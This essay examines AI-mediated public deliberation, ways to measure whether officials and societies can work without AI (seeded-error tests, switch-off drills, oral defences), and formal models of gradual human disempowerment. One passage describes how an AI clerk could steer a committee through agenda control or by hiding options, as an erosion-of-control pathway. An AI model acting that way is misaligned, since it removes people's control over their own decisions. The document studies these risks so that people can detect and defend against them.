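The best argument for AI mediation is that most people take no part in public deliberation now. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. Town halls are open to everyone in theory, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* points out that they favour people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking. They tend to exclude working parents, shift workers and people who aren't fluent in the language. A night-shift nurse who can't get to a meeting might be able to take part for 15 minutes on her phone.

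AI can also mediate among more people than any human mediator could. Tessler and colleagues (2026) imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then across the whole town, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. Human deliberation on this scale is slow. In an example from the same paper, the United States took 20 years to rewrite its rules for allocating donated kidneys through repeated public consultation, though the new rules were widely praised.

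The effect of mediation on people's skills probably depends on what they would have done otherwise. The nurse gets more practice than before at stating her view and answering criticism, though the practice is shallow, while someone who used to chair the town meeting gets less. A country could gain many citizens with a little practice and lose most of the people who knew how to run a meeting, and surveys of participation would detect only the first change.

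### Voting agents

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective decisions, would have AI take over more. In a 2018 TED talk, he proposed giving every citizen a software agent that learned their political views and voted on legislation for them. People could have a say on every bill without reading it or relying on a politician. In a 2024 study using data from Brazil, he and two colleagues found that language models could predict people's views on particular policies fairly well. Their predictions were more accurate than assuming that people agreed with everything proposed by the candidate closest to their politics.

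*Habermolt* (2026) extends the idea from voting to deliberation. People who use an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part. Habermolt would remove that limit by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

DemocracyNext objects that such agents leave citizens no chance to use any of the seven muscles, because they never have to examine a view, listen to anyone or reconsider. This objection is stronger against Habermolt than against Hidalgo. Most citizens have never studied a fisheries bill, so an agent that votes on one for them doesn't deprive them of any practice. It may represent them better than a party they chose for its tax policy. But people sometimes change their minds when they hear from someone a policy has hurt, and an agent that predicts their votes from their past views will miss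 this. If two agents deliberate and reach a compromise, their owners haven't heard each other's reasons or promised each other anything, so either could reasonably ignore the deal.

If an agent voted on routine bills and referred the difficult ones to its owner, she would keep some of the practice. But the agent would have to recognise which bills were difficult for her, and her past views are likely to be a poor guide on those bills.

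### Does the skill survive without the AI?

Whether AI mediation is harmful depends largely on whether groups that have used it later deliberate better or worse without it. They might learn good habits from the AI, as the customer-support agents in Tsipursky's example apparently did from suggested replies, or they might wait for somebody to summarise. No published study appears to have tested this directly.

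In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy by text, with no AI in the discussion. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot were 0.31 standard deviations better than those after the video, and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The written exercise made no detectable difference, and the chatbot helped only in groups whose members already disagreed.

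The trial shows that AI can prepare people to talk to one another without it. But the chatbot never mediated between participants, and the discussion followed within minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of AI mediation. The AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions and may have given higher scores to the kind of language it had encouraged, although human raters and another model gave similar scores.

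The second charity study by Parisi and colleagues can't show whether using AI facilitators affects how well a group later works without them. Each group did one round without AI and two with it, in random order, so some groups had already used two facilitators before their unaided round. But those groups had also practised the task twice, and no group did all three rounds alone, so the effects of practice and AI can't be separated. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI for a task harmed people's work on a follow-up exercise without it, but that was a short-term result for people working alone, so it doesn't settle the question for groups.

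The type of help probably matters, as it did for the mathematics students who used a chatbot or a guided tutor. An AI facilitator that prompts a quiet member to speak is probably less harmful than a system that writes the group's agreement. The analogy with the students is limited, because a group can forget how to settle a quarrel even if each member could still pass a test on the subject.

Human facilitators may also make groups dependent. DemocracyNext admits that a facilitator, human or AI, who does all the work can leave citizens no better at guiding a discussion than before. A fair test would therefore compare groups that had used an AI facilitator for months with groups that had used a human one and groups that had managed alone.

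### Keeping people in practice

DemocracyNext proposes a facilitator who gradually withdraws as the group learns to run itself. AI could send private hints to a resident who is chairing for the first time, such as a reminder that somebody hasn't spoken, and send fewer at each meeting. It could also produce a rough summary for the group to argue over and correct. Both designs leave people with work to do, so meetings take longer and sometimes go badly.

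Other designs let people rehearse. *FaciliTrain* (2026) lets them practise facilitation on simulated groups, and *Agora* (2026) uses AI characters based on real people's voices to teach them how to find consensus. Beginners can practise without taking up other people's time and make mistakes without upsetting a neighbour. But FaciliTrain's study had only 24 participants, half of them in a first round that mainly tested whether the system was easy to use. Simulated neighbours also can't hold someone to a promise after the exercise ends.

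A plain handbook may sometimes be enough to prepare people for a negotiation. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) compared one with two AI coaches in a trial of 267 people preparing to negotiate. People who used the handbook felt more capable than those who used either coach, apparently because people wanted an overview before getting advice one message at a time. The trial measured how people felt, not how well they negotiated, but a handbook is also cheap and works without AI.

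Practice at reaching agreement without AI takes a lot of time. Suppose a town of 1,000 residents has ten questions to settle in a year. At 15 minutes a question, AI mediation would take each resident two and a half hours. Settling one question at a three-hour meeting and the other nine through AI would take each resident five and a quarter hours, and settling all ten at meetings would take 30 hours. The town would also need about 100 people to chair tables of ten, but if residents took turns, chairing would be part of the practice.

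The night-shift nurse still couldn't come, so the meeting would again exclude some of the people AI had helped include. The town could pay for lost wages and childcare, as some courts do for jurors, but this would cost more than an app. It could also let people who couldn't attend send in their views through the AI, although they would then get less practice than those who attended.

Translation is harder to give up. DemocracyNext describes a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, an AI tool gave each member a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. This kind of help lets more people take part while they still do the deliberating themselves, so DemocracyNext is right that it weakens their skills very little. But if neighbours could talk to each other only through an AI translator, they couldn't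 organise at all when it was switched off. Such a town would need to know which residents spoke two of the languages and ask them to interpret at a meeting now and then.

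## Measuring what people and institutions can do without AI

A ministry can't tell how much its officials have forgotten from the figures it already collects, such as how many claims it decides, how quickly, and how often a tribunal overturns its decisions. If AI software gets 99 claims in 100 right and the officials approve whatever it proposes, the ministry will be 99 per cent accurate whether those officials could decide 90 claims in 100 correctly by themselves or only 40.

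An article in Social Europe in June 2026 argues that most institutions have this problem because nearly everything they measure about themselves is output, "the one thing AI reliably sustains". It cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. A finance department can put a value on those minutes, but it has no figure for what a junior official would have learned by doing the work.

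In school mathematics, students' marks can rise while their ability falls. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions over a decade with ALEKS, a mathematics learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, except when they were supervised. Their results on unsupervised assessments rose, so a school that looked only at those results would have thought its students were learning more. But on supervised questions that tested retention, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25 per cent, which would take a student from a 70 per cent chance of being right to about 64 per cent. The study inferred AI use from these patterns and didn't observe it directly, but it is hard to think of another cause that would raise one set of results and lower the other.

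AI companies hold far more data than any school, but it has the same limitation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of millions of conversations show what people asked for and what they got, but not whether they could later do the task alone. To find that out, researchers would need to measure each person's unaided ability before and after a period of AI use. Fan claims only that current data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations.

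### The dependency gap

A Social Europe article proposes a dependency index, for which institutions would regularly test what their people can do without AI and track the "dependency gap" between their assisted and unassisted performance. According to the article, almost no institution records this gap.

The gap between people's scores with and without AI can grow because they lose skills or because the AI improves, so it is easy to misread. The table shows officials' scores on the same test, with and without AI, in two different years.

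| What happened | Assisted score | Unassisted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | 80, then 95 | 70, then 70 | 10, then 25 |
| The officials got worse | 80, then 80 | 70, then 55 | 10, then 25 |
| Both got worse | 80, then 70 | 70, then 60 | 10, then 10 |

In the first row the gap grows by 15 points although nobody has lost skill. In the second it grows by the same amount because the officials have declined, and in the third they decline but the gap stays the same. To find out whether people are losing a skill, the ministry has to compare their unassisted scores with their earlier unassisted scores. The gap still helps with planning because it shows how much worse the service would get on the day the AI failed.

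The two comparisons give very different results for the Polish colonoscopy clinics. According to the counts in Healthcare in Europe, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations with AI (25.3 per cent) and in 22.4 per cent of those without it, a dependency gap of about 3 percentage points. But their unaided rate had been 28.4 per cent before the software arrived, so it had fallen by 6 points, twice the size of the gap. Their rate with AI was also lower than that earlier unaided rate.

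A simple calculation that treats every examination as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.5 to 7.5 points for the gap, so there may have been no gap. The interval for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 points. A clinic that tracked only the dependency index could have missed the decline and concluded that its doctors hardly depended on the software.

But the fall is also harder to interpret than the gap, which compares examinations from the same months, because the clinics' patients and workload changed between the periods being compared. A clinic could avoid much of this problem by asking its doctors to judge similar sets of recorded examinations before the software arrives and every year afterwards. It could also compare its doctors with those at a clinic that hasn't adopted the software.

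The assisted and unassisted tests also have to match. Fan looked at public data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments they could do with AI than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams differed in format, timing and stakes, and many students did better on coursework than in exams even before AI existed.

Another problem is that people get better at a test by repeating it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, over about an hour, people who never asked for help went from placing 2.03 objects correctly per minute to placing 3.86. Officials who take a similar test every year might likewise keep their scores up while their work on real claims gets worse.

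Comparing people with their own past performance also won't detect skills they never learned. All three groups in the puzzle experiment improved, but the group with cheap AI help gained 1.32 objects a minute, while the group without AI gained 1.95. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the people with cheap help learned less without losing any skill they had. A ministry would therefore need to compare recruits after two years in the job with earlier recruits at the same stage, which it can do only if it tested some of those earlier recruits before the AI arrived.

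Using AI doesn't always lower people's scores on tests taken without it. Fan describes a trial with 211 students in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 per cent of the others. Most of the gain was still there a week later. An institution that tests its staff this way might find that their skills haven't declined.

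### Planting errors

Many officials no longer decide claims and only check the AI's decisions. A seeded-error test measures how well they do this by placing known mistakes among the items they review. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a blog post, recommends it to find out whether people are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. The ministry could introduce errors into 60 correct decisions, mix them in with the others and count how many its reviewers caught. It would have to correct any they missed before the letters went out.

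Even if the reviewers caught all 60 errors, they might miss some in future. Reviewers who miss a share *p* of all errors have a (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ chance of catching 60 in a row. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Reviewers who missed 5 per cent or more would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, so the ministry could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate was below about 5 per cent.

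As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of planted errors. The ministry would need to plant about 300 errors to lower the limit to 1 per cent. With only 10, the exact limit is 26 per cent. If the reviewers missed one of the 60, the limit would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 8.

These limits apply to the reviewers as a group. If each of 20 reviewers saw three planted errors, a reviewer who caught all three might still miss more than half of the errors she encounters.

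The ministry also has to count false alarms, which are correct decisions that a reviewer flags as wrong, because a reviewer could catch all 60 errors by flagging every decision without reading it. A simple score that prevents this subtracts the percentage of correct decisions flagged from the percentage of errors caught. Flagging everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as flagging nothing, while a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors and flags 5 per cent of correct decisions scores 85.

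Even a low false-alarm rate can cause trouble when real errors are rare. Suppose the AI gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of errors but also flag 5 per cent of correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions, they will catch 95 of the 100 errors and raise 4,995 false alarms. Only about one flag in 54 will be right, so thousands of claimants will wait longer needlessly, and whoever handles the flags may stop taking them seriously.

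Rare errors are also hard to test for realistically. If the AI made one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the ministry would have to spread 60 planted errors over 600,000 decisions to match that rate. It could instead plant one in every 500, for example, and use only 30,000 decisions. But reviewers who keep finding mistakes will probably stay more alert than those who almost never see one, so they may do better in the test than in their normal work.

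The type of error also matters. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) tested 31 researchers on a paper each had written and on an unfamiliar one. For some questions, they had to choose which of several versions of a claim matched the paper. These questions barely distinguished a paper's authors from other readers, because people could find the answers by searching the text. Given one test on a researcher's own paper and one on an unfamiliar paper, the scores on these questions would identify which was which only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

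If a ministry tested its reviewers by planting wrong dates and arithmetic errors, it would learn whether they were careful, but not whether they understood the rule. A better planted error might follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, such as treating a year's back pay as one month's income. Experienced officials would have to agree beforehand that this was a mistake. If they couldn't, the ministry would have learned that they disagree about how to apply the rule, which is more important than the reviewers' scores.

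### Switching the AI off

Social Europe observes that most institutions adopting AI have no equivalent of pilots' practice at flying by hand. A drill with the AI switched off would show whether an institution could keep working. It would also remove some of the guesswork from the recoverability test, because a ministry could time how long it took to restore a service. If claimants can manage for 10 days without a payment and the ministry needs 14 days to start paying them by hand, the ministry fails the test by four days.

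The ministry has to define in advance what counts as restoring the service. Suppose it normally decides 2,000 claims a day, and its officials can decide 500 by hand. They might make the first payment within hours, but after ten days 15,000 claims would be waiting. If 400 of each day's claims came from people with no other money, and officials could identify those and decide them first, the most urgent part of the service would continue. A report that the ministry "resumed payments on the first day" would be accurate whether or not officials had put the urgent claims first.

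Drills can reveal dependencies that tests of individual officials would miss. The officials may know the rule but find that the staff rota, the telephone system and the only up-to-date list of claimants all rely on the AI they have just switched off. But a slow recovery doesn't show whether the problem was a lack of skill, staff or records, so the ministry would need other tests to find out.

The strongest objection is that switching off a good AI can hurt the people it serves. If the difference between the Polish clinics' assisted and unassisted rates is real, 1,000 examinations without the software would leave about 30 patients with adenomas that doctors would have found with it. That is serious harm for a clinic to accept in order to learn how well its staff work unaided. A doctor could examine the patient unaided and then look again with the software, but this takes longer, and she may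 be less careful the first time if she knows she will look again.

An easier option is for the ministry to have officials decide copies of real claims by hand while the AI's decisions go out as usual. No claimant loses anything, and the ministry can compare the two sets of decisions. But the officials won't have to deal with anxious claimants on the phone or switch from one system to the other. Turning off the AI in a single office would be more realistic, although its staff could still call a colleague whose system was working.

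Readiness for rare emergencies is even harder to measure, because no government would black out its whole country for practice. Grid companies can test the parts of a restart separately, but the whole restart can be unreliable even when each part usually works. If a restart has ten steps and each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will work only about 60 per cent of the time. In a real emergency the failures may not be independent, as the Ukrainian companies found when attackers damaged several systems at once. Operators can practise the whole sequence in simulators, but only for failures that somebody thought to include. A good record in drills is therefore better evidence that people can handle an ordinary outage than that they could handle a catastrophe.

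### Defending the work aloud

Testing people without AI would be pointless for some tasks, because they will always have it and nobody would be harmed if they couldn't do the task alone. But they may still have to answer for the result. Yao compares three ways to assess such work. A school can judge only the finished essay, which may show nothing about the student. It can try to make students write essays themselves, which tends to lead to surveillance and can penalise students who use AI legitimately. Yao prefers the third way, letting students use AI and then checking whether they can explain their choices, answer objections and apply what they have learned to a new case.

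Yao suggests oral defences, short notes on how the student worked, and in-class exercises that change the original problem. He advises against making students hand in every prompt, because this creates a long record that nobody reads and that reveals little about their judgement. A panel could test an official in a similar way by asking her to justify a decision that the AI had drafted, then asking what she would do if the claimant's earnings had come from a lodger instead of a job. If she had only memorised the AI's explanation, she would probably struggle with the second question.

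The computer science conference STOC now requires author videos, which are a similar test for researchers. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, each video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers want to avoid talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

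The instructions don't mention live questions, which is a serious weakness. An author could learn a script that an AI had written, and reviewers watching a recording can't ask what happens if one assumption changes. One author's talk also doesn't show that the others understand the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, so watching all the videos would take between 555 and 833 hours. If only one person watches each video, that is roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Live questioning would also mean finding a time that suited everyone. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and it is too early to judge the rules because authors won't hear whether their papers have been accepted until 1 February 2027.

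The study by Payan and colleagues suggests that questions can reveal more about what researchers understand than a talk can, and also indicates how often questions can be unfair. An AI model wrote eight questions about each paper, including why its authors had chosen a method and when their findings might not hold. Researchers had 15 minutes to type their answers under supervision. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. One researcher, who had prepared for the unfamiliar paper by asking an AI to walk through it, scored 1.3 on that paper and 51 on their own. The scores would correctly distinguish a test on a researcher's own paper from one on an unfamiliar paper about 90 per cent of the time.

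That is impressive for such a short test, but even at its best setting it wrongly classed about one author in five as a non-author. If one honest author of each STOC paper took it, about 333 would fail. Payan and colleagues mostly blame the automated marking, which was too strict about what counted as correct. One researcher lost marks when describing something they had invented. Another scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper after five minutes' preparation, almost as much as on their own paper. Payan and colleagues sensibly warn against treating a failed test as proof of misconduct.

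Passing a test doesn't prove much about conduct either. Someone who could have checked a result may not have done so, and an official who can later defend a decision well may have approved it without reading it.

If nobody in the ministry understands the rule, a panel of its own staff can't judge her answers. The ministry could use an AI to mark them, as Payan and colleagues did, but it would then be relying on AI to test whether it can do without AI. Retired officials would be better examiners while some are still available.

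### Being able to and being willing to

People prepare for tests when they know the date, which is sometimes useful. An official who spends a week learning why the income rule exists because a panel will ask her about it knows more afterwards, and some of the researchers thought questions like theirs would help people prepare for presentations. But her score will show what she can do after a week's study, which she won't have time for before an outage. The ministry could announce that it will test one office in ten each year without saying which, and change the questions each time. Comparing scores from announced and unannounced tests would show how much last-minute preparation raises them.

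Skill and motivation are also hard to separate. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials in which people did better with AI help, but gave up more readily and did worse once they no longer had it. According to Fan, the trials had 1,222 participants, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Some of them may have lost the habit of trying more than the ability to do the task. An official who had lost that habit might do well in a supervised exam, where she has a reason to keep going, and still accept the AI's answer in her everyday work.

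To check whether reviewers are missing errors they know how to find, the ministry could plant the same kind of errors in an exam and in their daily work. If reviewers catch 57 of 60 in the exam but only 30 of 60 at work, they have the skill and something else is stopping them. They may be short of time, bored, or inclined to think the AI is usually right. More training probably wouldn't help much, but giving each reviewer fewer cases might.

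Officials may also notice an error and keep quiet. One researcher who did badly on an unfamiliar paper in the greCAPTCHA study suspected that the paper had serious flaws, but began to doubt their own judgement. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that planted errors won't reveal the institutional reasons why oversight fails, such as fear of legal liability or slow responses to correctly identified problems. The ministry could detect some of these failures by counting an error as caught only once somebody has corrected the decision. It still couldn't be sure that the same officials would overrule the AI in a case that mattered, with a minister waiting and their own jobs at risk if they were wrong.

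## Measuring whether a whole society could still govern itself

The country might be unable to change its income rule even if every official in the ministry passes every test. Changing the rule also takes claimants who object, somebody who can turn their complaint into a case, a tribunal or newspaper that takes it up, and legislators who act on it. Testing these people one at a time won't show whether they can reach one another.

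In one hypothetical country, nine adults in ten can explain what the benefit is for, but the advice offices and local papers have closed, and legislators forward all complaints to the ministry's AI. In another, only three in ten can explain it, but a claimant can walk into an advice office whose staff know a reporter and a member of the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry. The second country is more likely to fix an unfair rule, even though the first would do far better in a survey.

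Researchers have mostly measured individuals, because that is easier. *Who's in Charge?* in principle covers every form of disempowerment, but it examines one that affects individuals because researchers can study it. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). In the data from users' feedback, the potential for disempowerment rose over time, for uncertain reasons. Even if researchers could explain the rise, they still wouldn't know whether those users could organise a campaign together.

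*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further by combining individual scores. It defines a person's power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and proposes an AI that tries to increase people's total power and spread it fairly. But it doesn't investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. That omission matters a lot for self-government. An advice worker, for example, is useful mainly because she makes claimants more powerful.

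A total can also rise while the society gets weaker. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge, which their community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances to decide well. When people learn for themselves, they also add to the shared knowledge. A very accurate AI may help each person decide better for a while, but it also gives them less reason to learn, so the shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the shared knowledge has a critical threshold, and moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than very accurate AI. This is a theoretical result, and nobody knows where the threshold would be in a real country. But it is a reason to measure what a community knows separately from how well its members are doing.

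### Counting decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, is the most developed attempt to measure a group's control over its own decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can get what they agree on, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

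Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is how decisive coalitions are distributed, for example whether one small group decides everything or different groups decide different things. The other two are the size and membership of the minimal coalitions.

Suppose a committee of five sets benefit rules by majority vote. Any three members can pass a rule, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members.

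| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, and each seat belongs to six of them, so only their composition shows that anything has changed. The number of all-AI coalitions gives late warning, because it is still zero with two AI members and rises to one only with three. By then the AI members have a majority, and the two remaining people can't pass anything without an AI's vote. The number of all-human coalitions gives earlier warning, because it falls from ten to four as soon as the first AI joins.

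Neither number accounts for how members tend to vote. Two AI members that run on the same model will probably vote together, and then they need only one of the three humans to agree with them. If each human sides with them half the time, independently of the others, the AI members will win seven out of eight votes on average, even though the table shows no all-AI coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux call replacing members in this way AI enfranchisement. Their model also covers human disenfranchisement, in which people simply lose their places. If the ministry abolished two seats because software had taken over their work, any two of the three remaining people could pass a rule. Fewer people would then hold power, even though every coalition would still be human.

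The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the choices that reach people. Suppose the committee has five human members and three options: keep the income rule, exempt more wages, or raise the basic payment. Two members prefer them in that order. Two others prefer exempting more wages, then raising the payment, then keeping the rule. The fifth prefers raising the payment, then keeping the rule, then exempting more wages. In votes between two options, keeping the rule beats exempting more wages by 3 to 2, exempting more wages beats raising the payment by 4 to 1, and raising the payment beats keeping the rule by 3 to 2.

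So if the members vote honestly, the outcome depends on which pair of options they vote on first. If they first choose between keeping the rule and exempting wages, keeping the rule wins and then loses to raising the payment. Each of the other two starting pairs leads to a different final winner. An AI clerk that chose the order could therefore get any of the three results, even though all ten minimal coalitions would still consist only of humans. More simply, the clerk could leave an option off the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest pathway, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw.

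The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux thinks people might be unable to recover from it, because the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. But the formal definition doesn't match this danger very well. Three generals who ruled a country by unanimous agreement would form a single minimal coalition, and so meet the definition, without any AI. The committee of five AIs in the table doesn't meet it, because it has ten minimal coalitions, even though no human has a vote. Anyone tracking how close a society is to the end state therefore also has to track who belongs to the coalitions.

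### People who approve whatever they see

Counting coalitions measures only formal power. Five people who approve everything an AI drafts still form ten all-human coalitions, so their committee would score the same as one that debated every clause.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. If an AI gets 10 recommendations in 100 wrong and its reviewers notice only one of the mistakes, they override it 1 per cent of the time. Reviewers who notice every mistake made by a better AI, which gets one recommendation in 100 wrong, have the same override rate. Deliberately adding errors to the recommendations would show which reviewers miss more, but a parliament can hardly do that with its own laws.

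RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which the count of coalitions does not measure. They say restoring it would require people to keep up the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating.

### Forecasts and dashboards

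David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some of his co-authors, including Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, were trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted to turn vague claims about people losing influence into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could bet on. In July 2026, the index wasn't among the three that Metaculus listed. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI.

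Duvenaud acknowledges that the work is difficult because indicators can be ambiguous. He had suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease, since a sharp fall might mean that people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting, but it might also mean that public health had improved. He compares people to a turkey that takes each daily feeding as further evidence that the farmer is on its side, until the farmer kills it. Benefit payments that arrive on time could give people the same false reassurance.

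He also expects people to manipulate the measures that matter most. If an index tracked the share of national income that went to humans, for example, people would fight over whether part-human, part-AI beings counted as human. That dispute is a long way off, but a ministry that wants to look good could game an index much sooner.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the forecasting index of that name for letting anyone see its questions and how they fit together. One question is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in an American state election in 2026, which forecasters gave a 3.5 per cent chance. A similar index for self-government could include the question of whether a court will overturn an AI-drafted regulation by 2030. But forecasters would be predicting only whether this happens, and courts might overturn nothing either because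 the regulations were good or because judges had stopped reading them.

Dashboards of AI adoption have a related weakness. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, gathers measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If AI writes all of everyone's code, people may have lost control of their software, or they may be getting more done. Boudreaux, whose work is about the risk of losing agency, says AI has increased his own in many ways by letting him build apps and simulations he never expected to make.

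The objection seems right. If software decided every claim in two ministries, a dashboard would show 100 per cent adoption for both, even if only one still had officials who could explain and rewrite the rules. The blog post suggests also interviewing the people who use the AI, and asking how well they can predict what a system will do. It points out that someone with a remote control for the whole universe isn't very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do. Adoption figures are still useful for deciding where to look, since people are unlikely to have lost a skill to AI in a field that hardly uses it.

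### Surveys of adults and students

Governments already pay for large surveys of people's skills. The biggest for adults is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC. Its latest round tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries in 2022 and 2023, according to slides by Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education and skills. It covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means solving problems as circumstances change.

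According to OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), both skills declined or stagnated in most of the countries, and in many of them literacy fell most among the adults who were already weakest. On average, 18 per cent of adults lacked basic proficiency in all three subjects, according to OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. Finland was an exception to the decline. Its literacy score rose by 15 points to 296, while Japan's fell by 6 to 289 (OECD, *Insights and Interpretations*, 2024).

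AI chatbots could have caused very little of this decline, because the earlier round took place between 2012 and 2018 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. This timing also makes the survey a useful record of what adults could do just before chatbots became common, since nobody can collect such a baseline later.

PIAAC doesn't test civic skills, however. OECD's *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter?* reports that weak basic skills are associated with poorer civic outcomes, but this is a correlation, and many people who read well have never appealed against an official decision. AI may also weaken the link, since someone who struggles with a ministry's letter can now ask an assistant to explain it.

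The closest thing to an international test of civic knowledge is the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), which tests students of about 14. Across the countries that took part in both of the last two rounds, average scores were lower in 2022 than in 2016. The 2022 round came too early for chatbots to have had much effect. ICCS also tests children who have had little chance to use what they know, so a high score doesn't show that a country's adults could do things like chair a public meeting.

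From 2029, the OECD's PISA survey of 15-year-olds will include a test of media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Students will work in simulated online environments with social media and AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*. The test should show how well young people judge what an AI gives them, an important civic skill. But there are no results yet, and a test of using AI well won't show what the same students could do without it.

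Other projects rate institutions. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* draws on more than 4,200 experts, who help measure over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. These ratings could show that a country's courts had lost their independence from the government. An outside expert would find it much harder to notice that judges who were still independent of the government had all begun to copy their reasoning from the same AI.

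### What a usable measure would combine

A better way to measure this would be to take a task that self-government involves and ask four questions about it. The table applies them to two tasks discussed earlier.

| | Changing a benefit rule | Restarting the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Can people do it without AI? | Officials and advice workers predict whom an amendment would hurt, and a panel checks their answers | Crews restart part of the network by hand |
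| Who holds the skill? | How many claimants can reach somebody who understands the rule | How many crews can reach each substation within hours |
| Are successors being trained? | How many recruits have decided claims themselves | How many trainees there are for each expected retirement |
| Does using the skill change anything? | How many sound objections lead to a different decision or rule | Whether the operators would get control if parliament ordered it |

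National averages are a poor answer to the second question. Suppose 30 per cent of adults could help a neighbour to appeal, and a claimant asks five people she knows. If those five were a random sample of the country, the chance that at least one could help would be about 83 per cent. But people tend to know others like themselves. If all five come from a neighbourhood where only 5 per cent of adults could help, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. The ministry would need to know how the skill was spread, especially among the people its decisions affect most.

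The fourth question is the hardest, and it matters because people can keep a skill after losing the influence that made it useful, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. One approach would be to follow a random sample of complaints from beginning to end. An independent panel could decide which were sound without knowing how the ministry had responded. If 40 out of 200 were sound and the ministry changed its decision in 30 of those cases, that would show that sound objections usually work. If it changed its decision in only two, more training for claimants would waste money. But this method would miss people who never complained.

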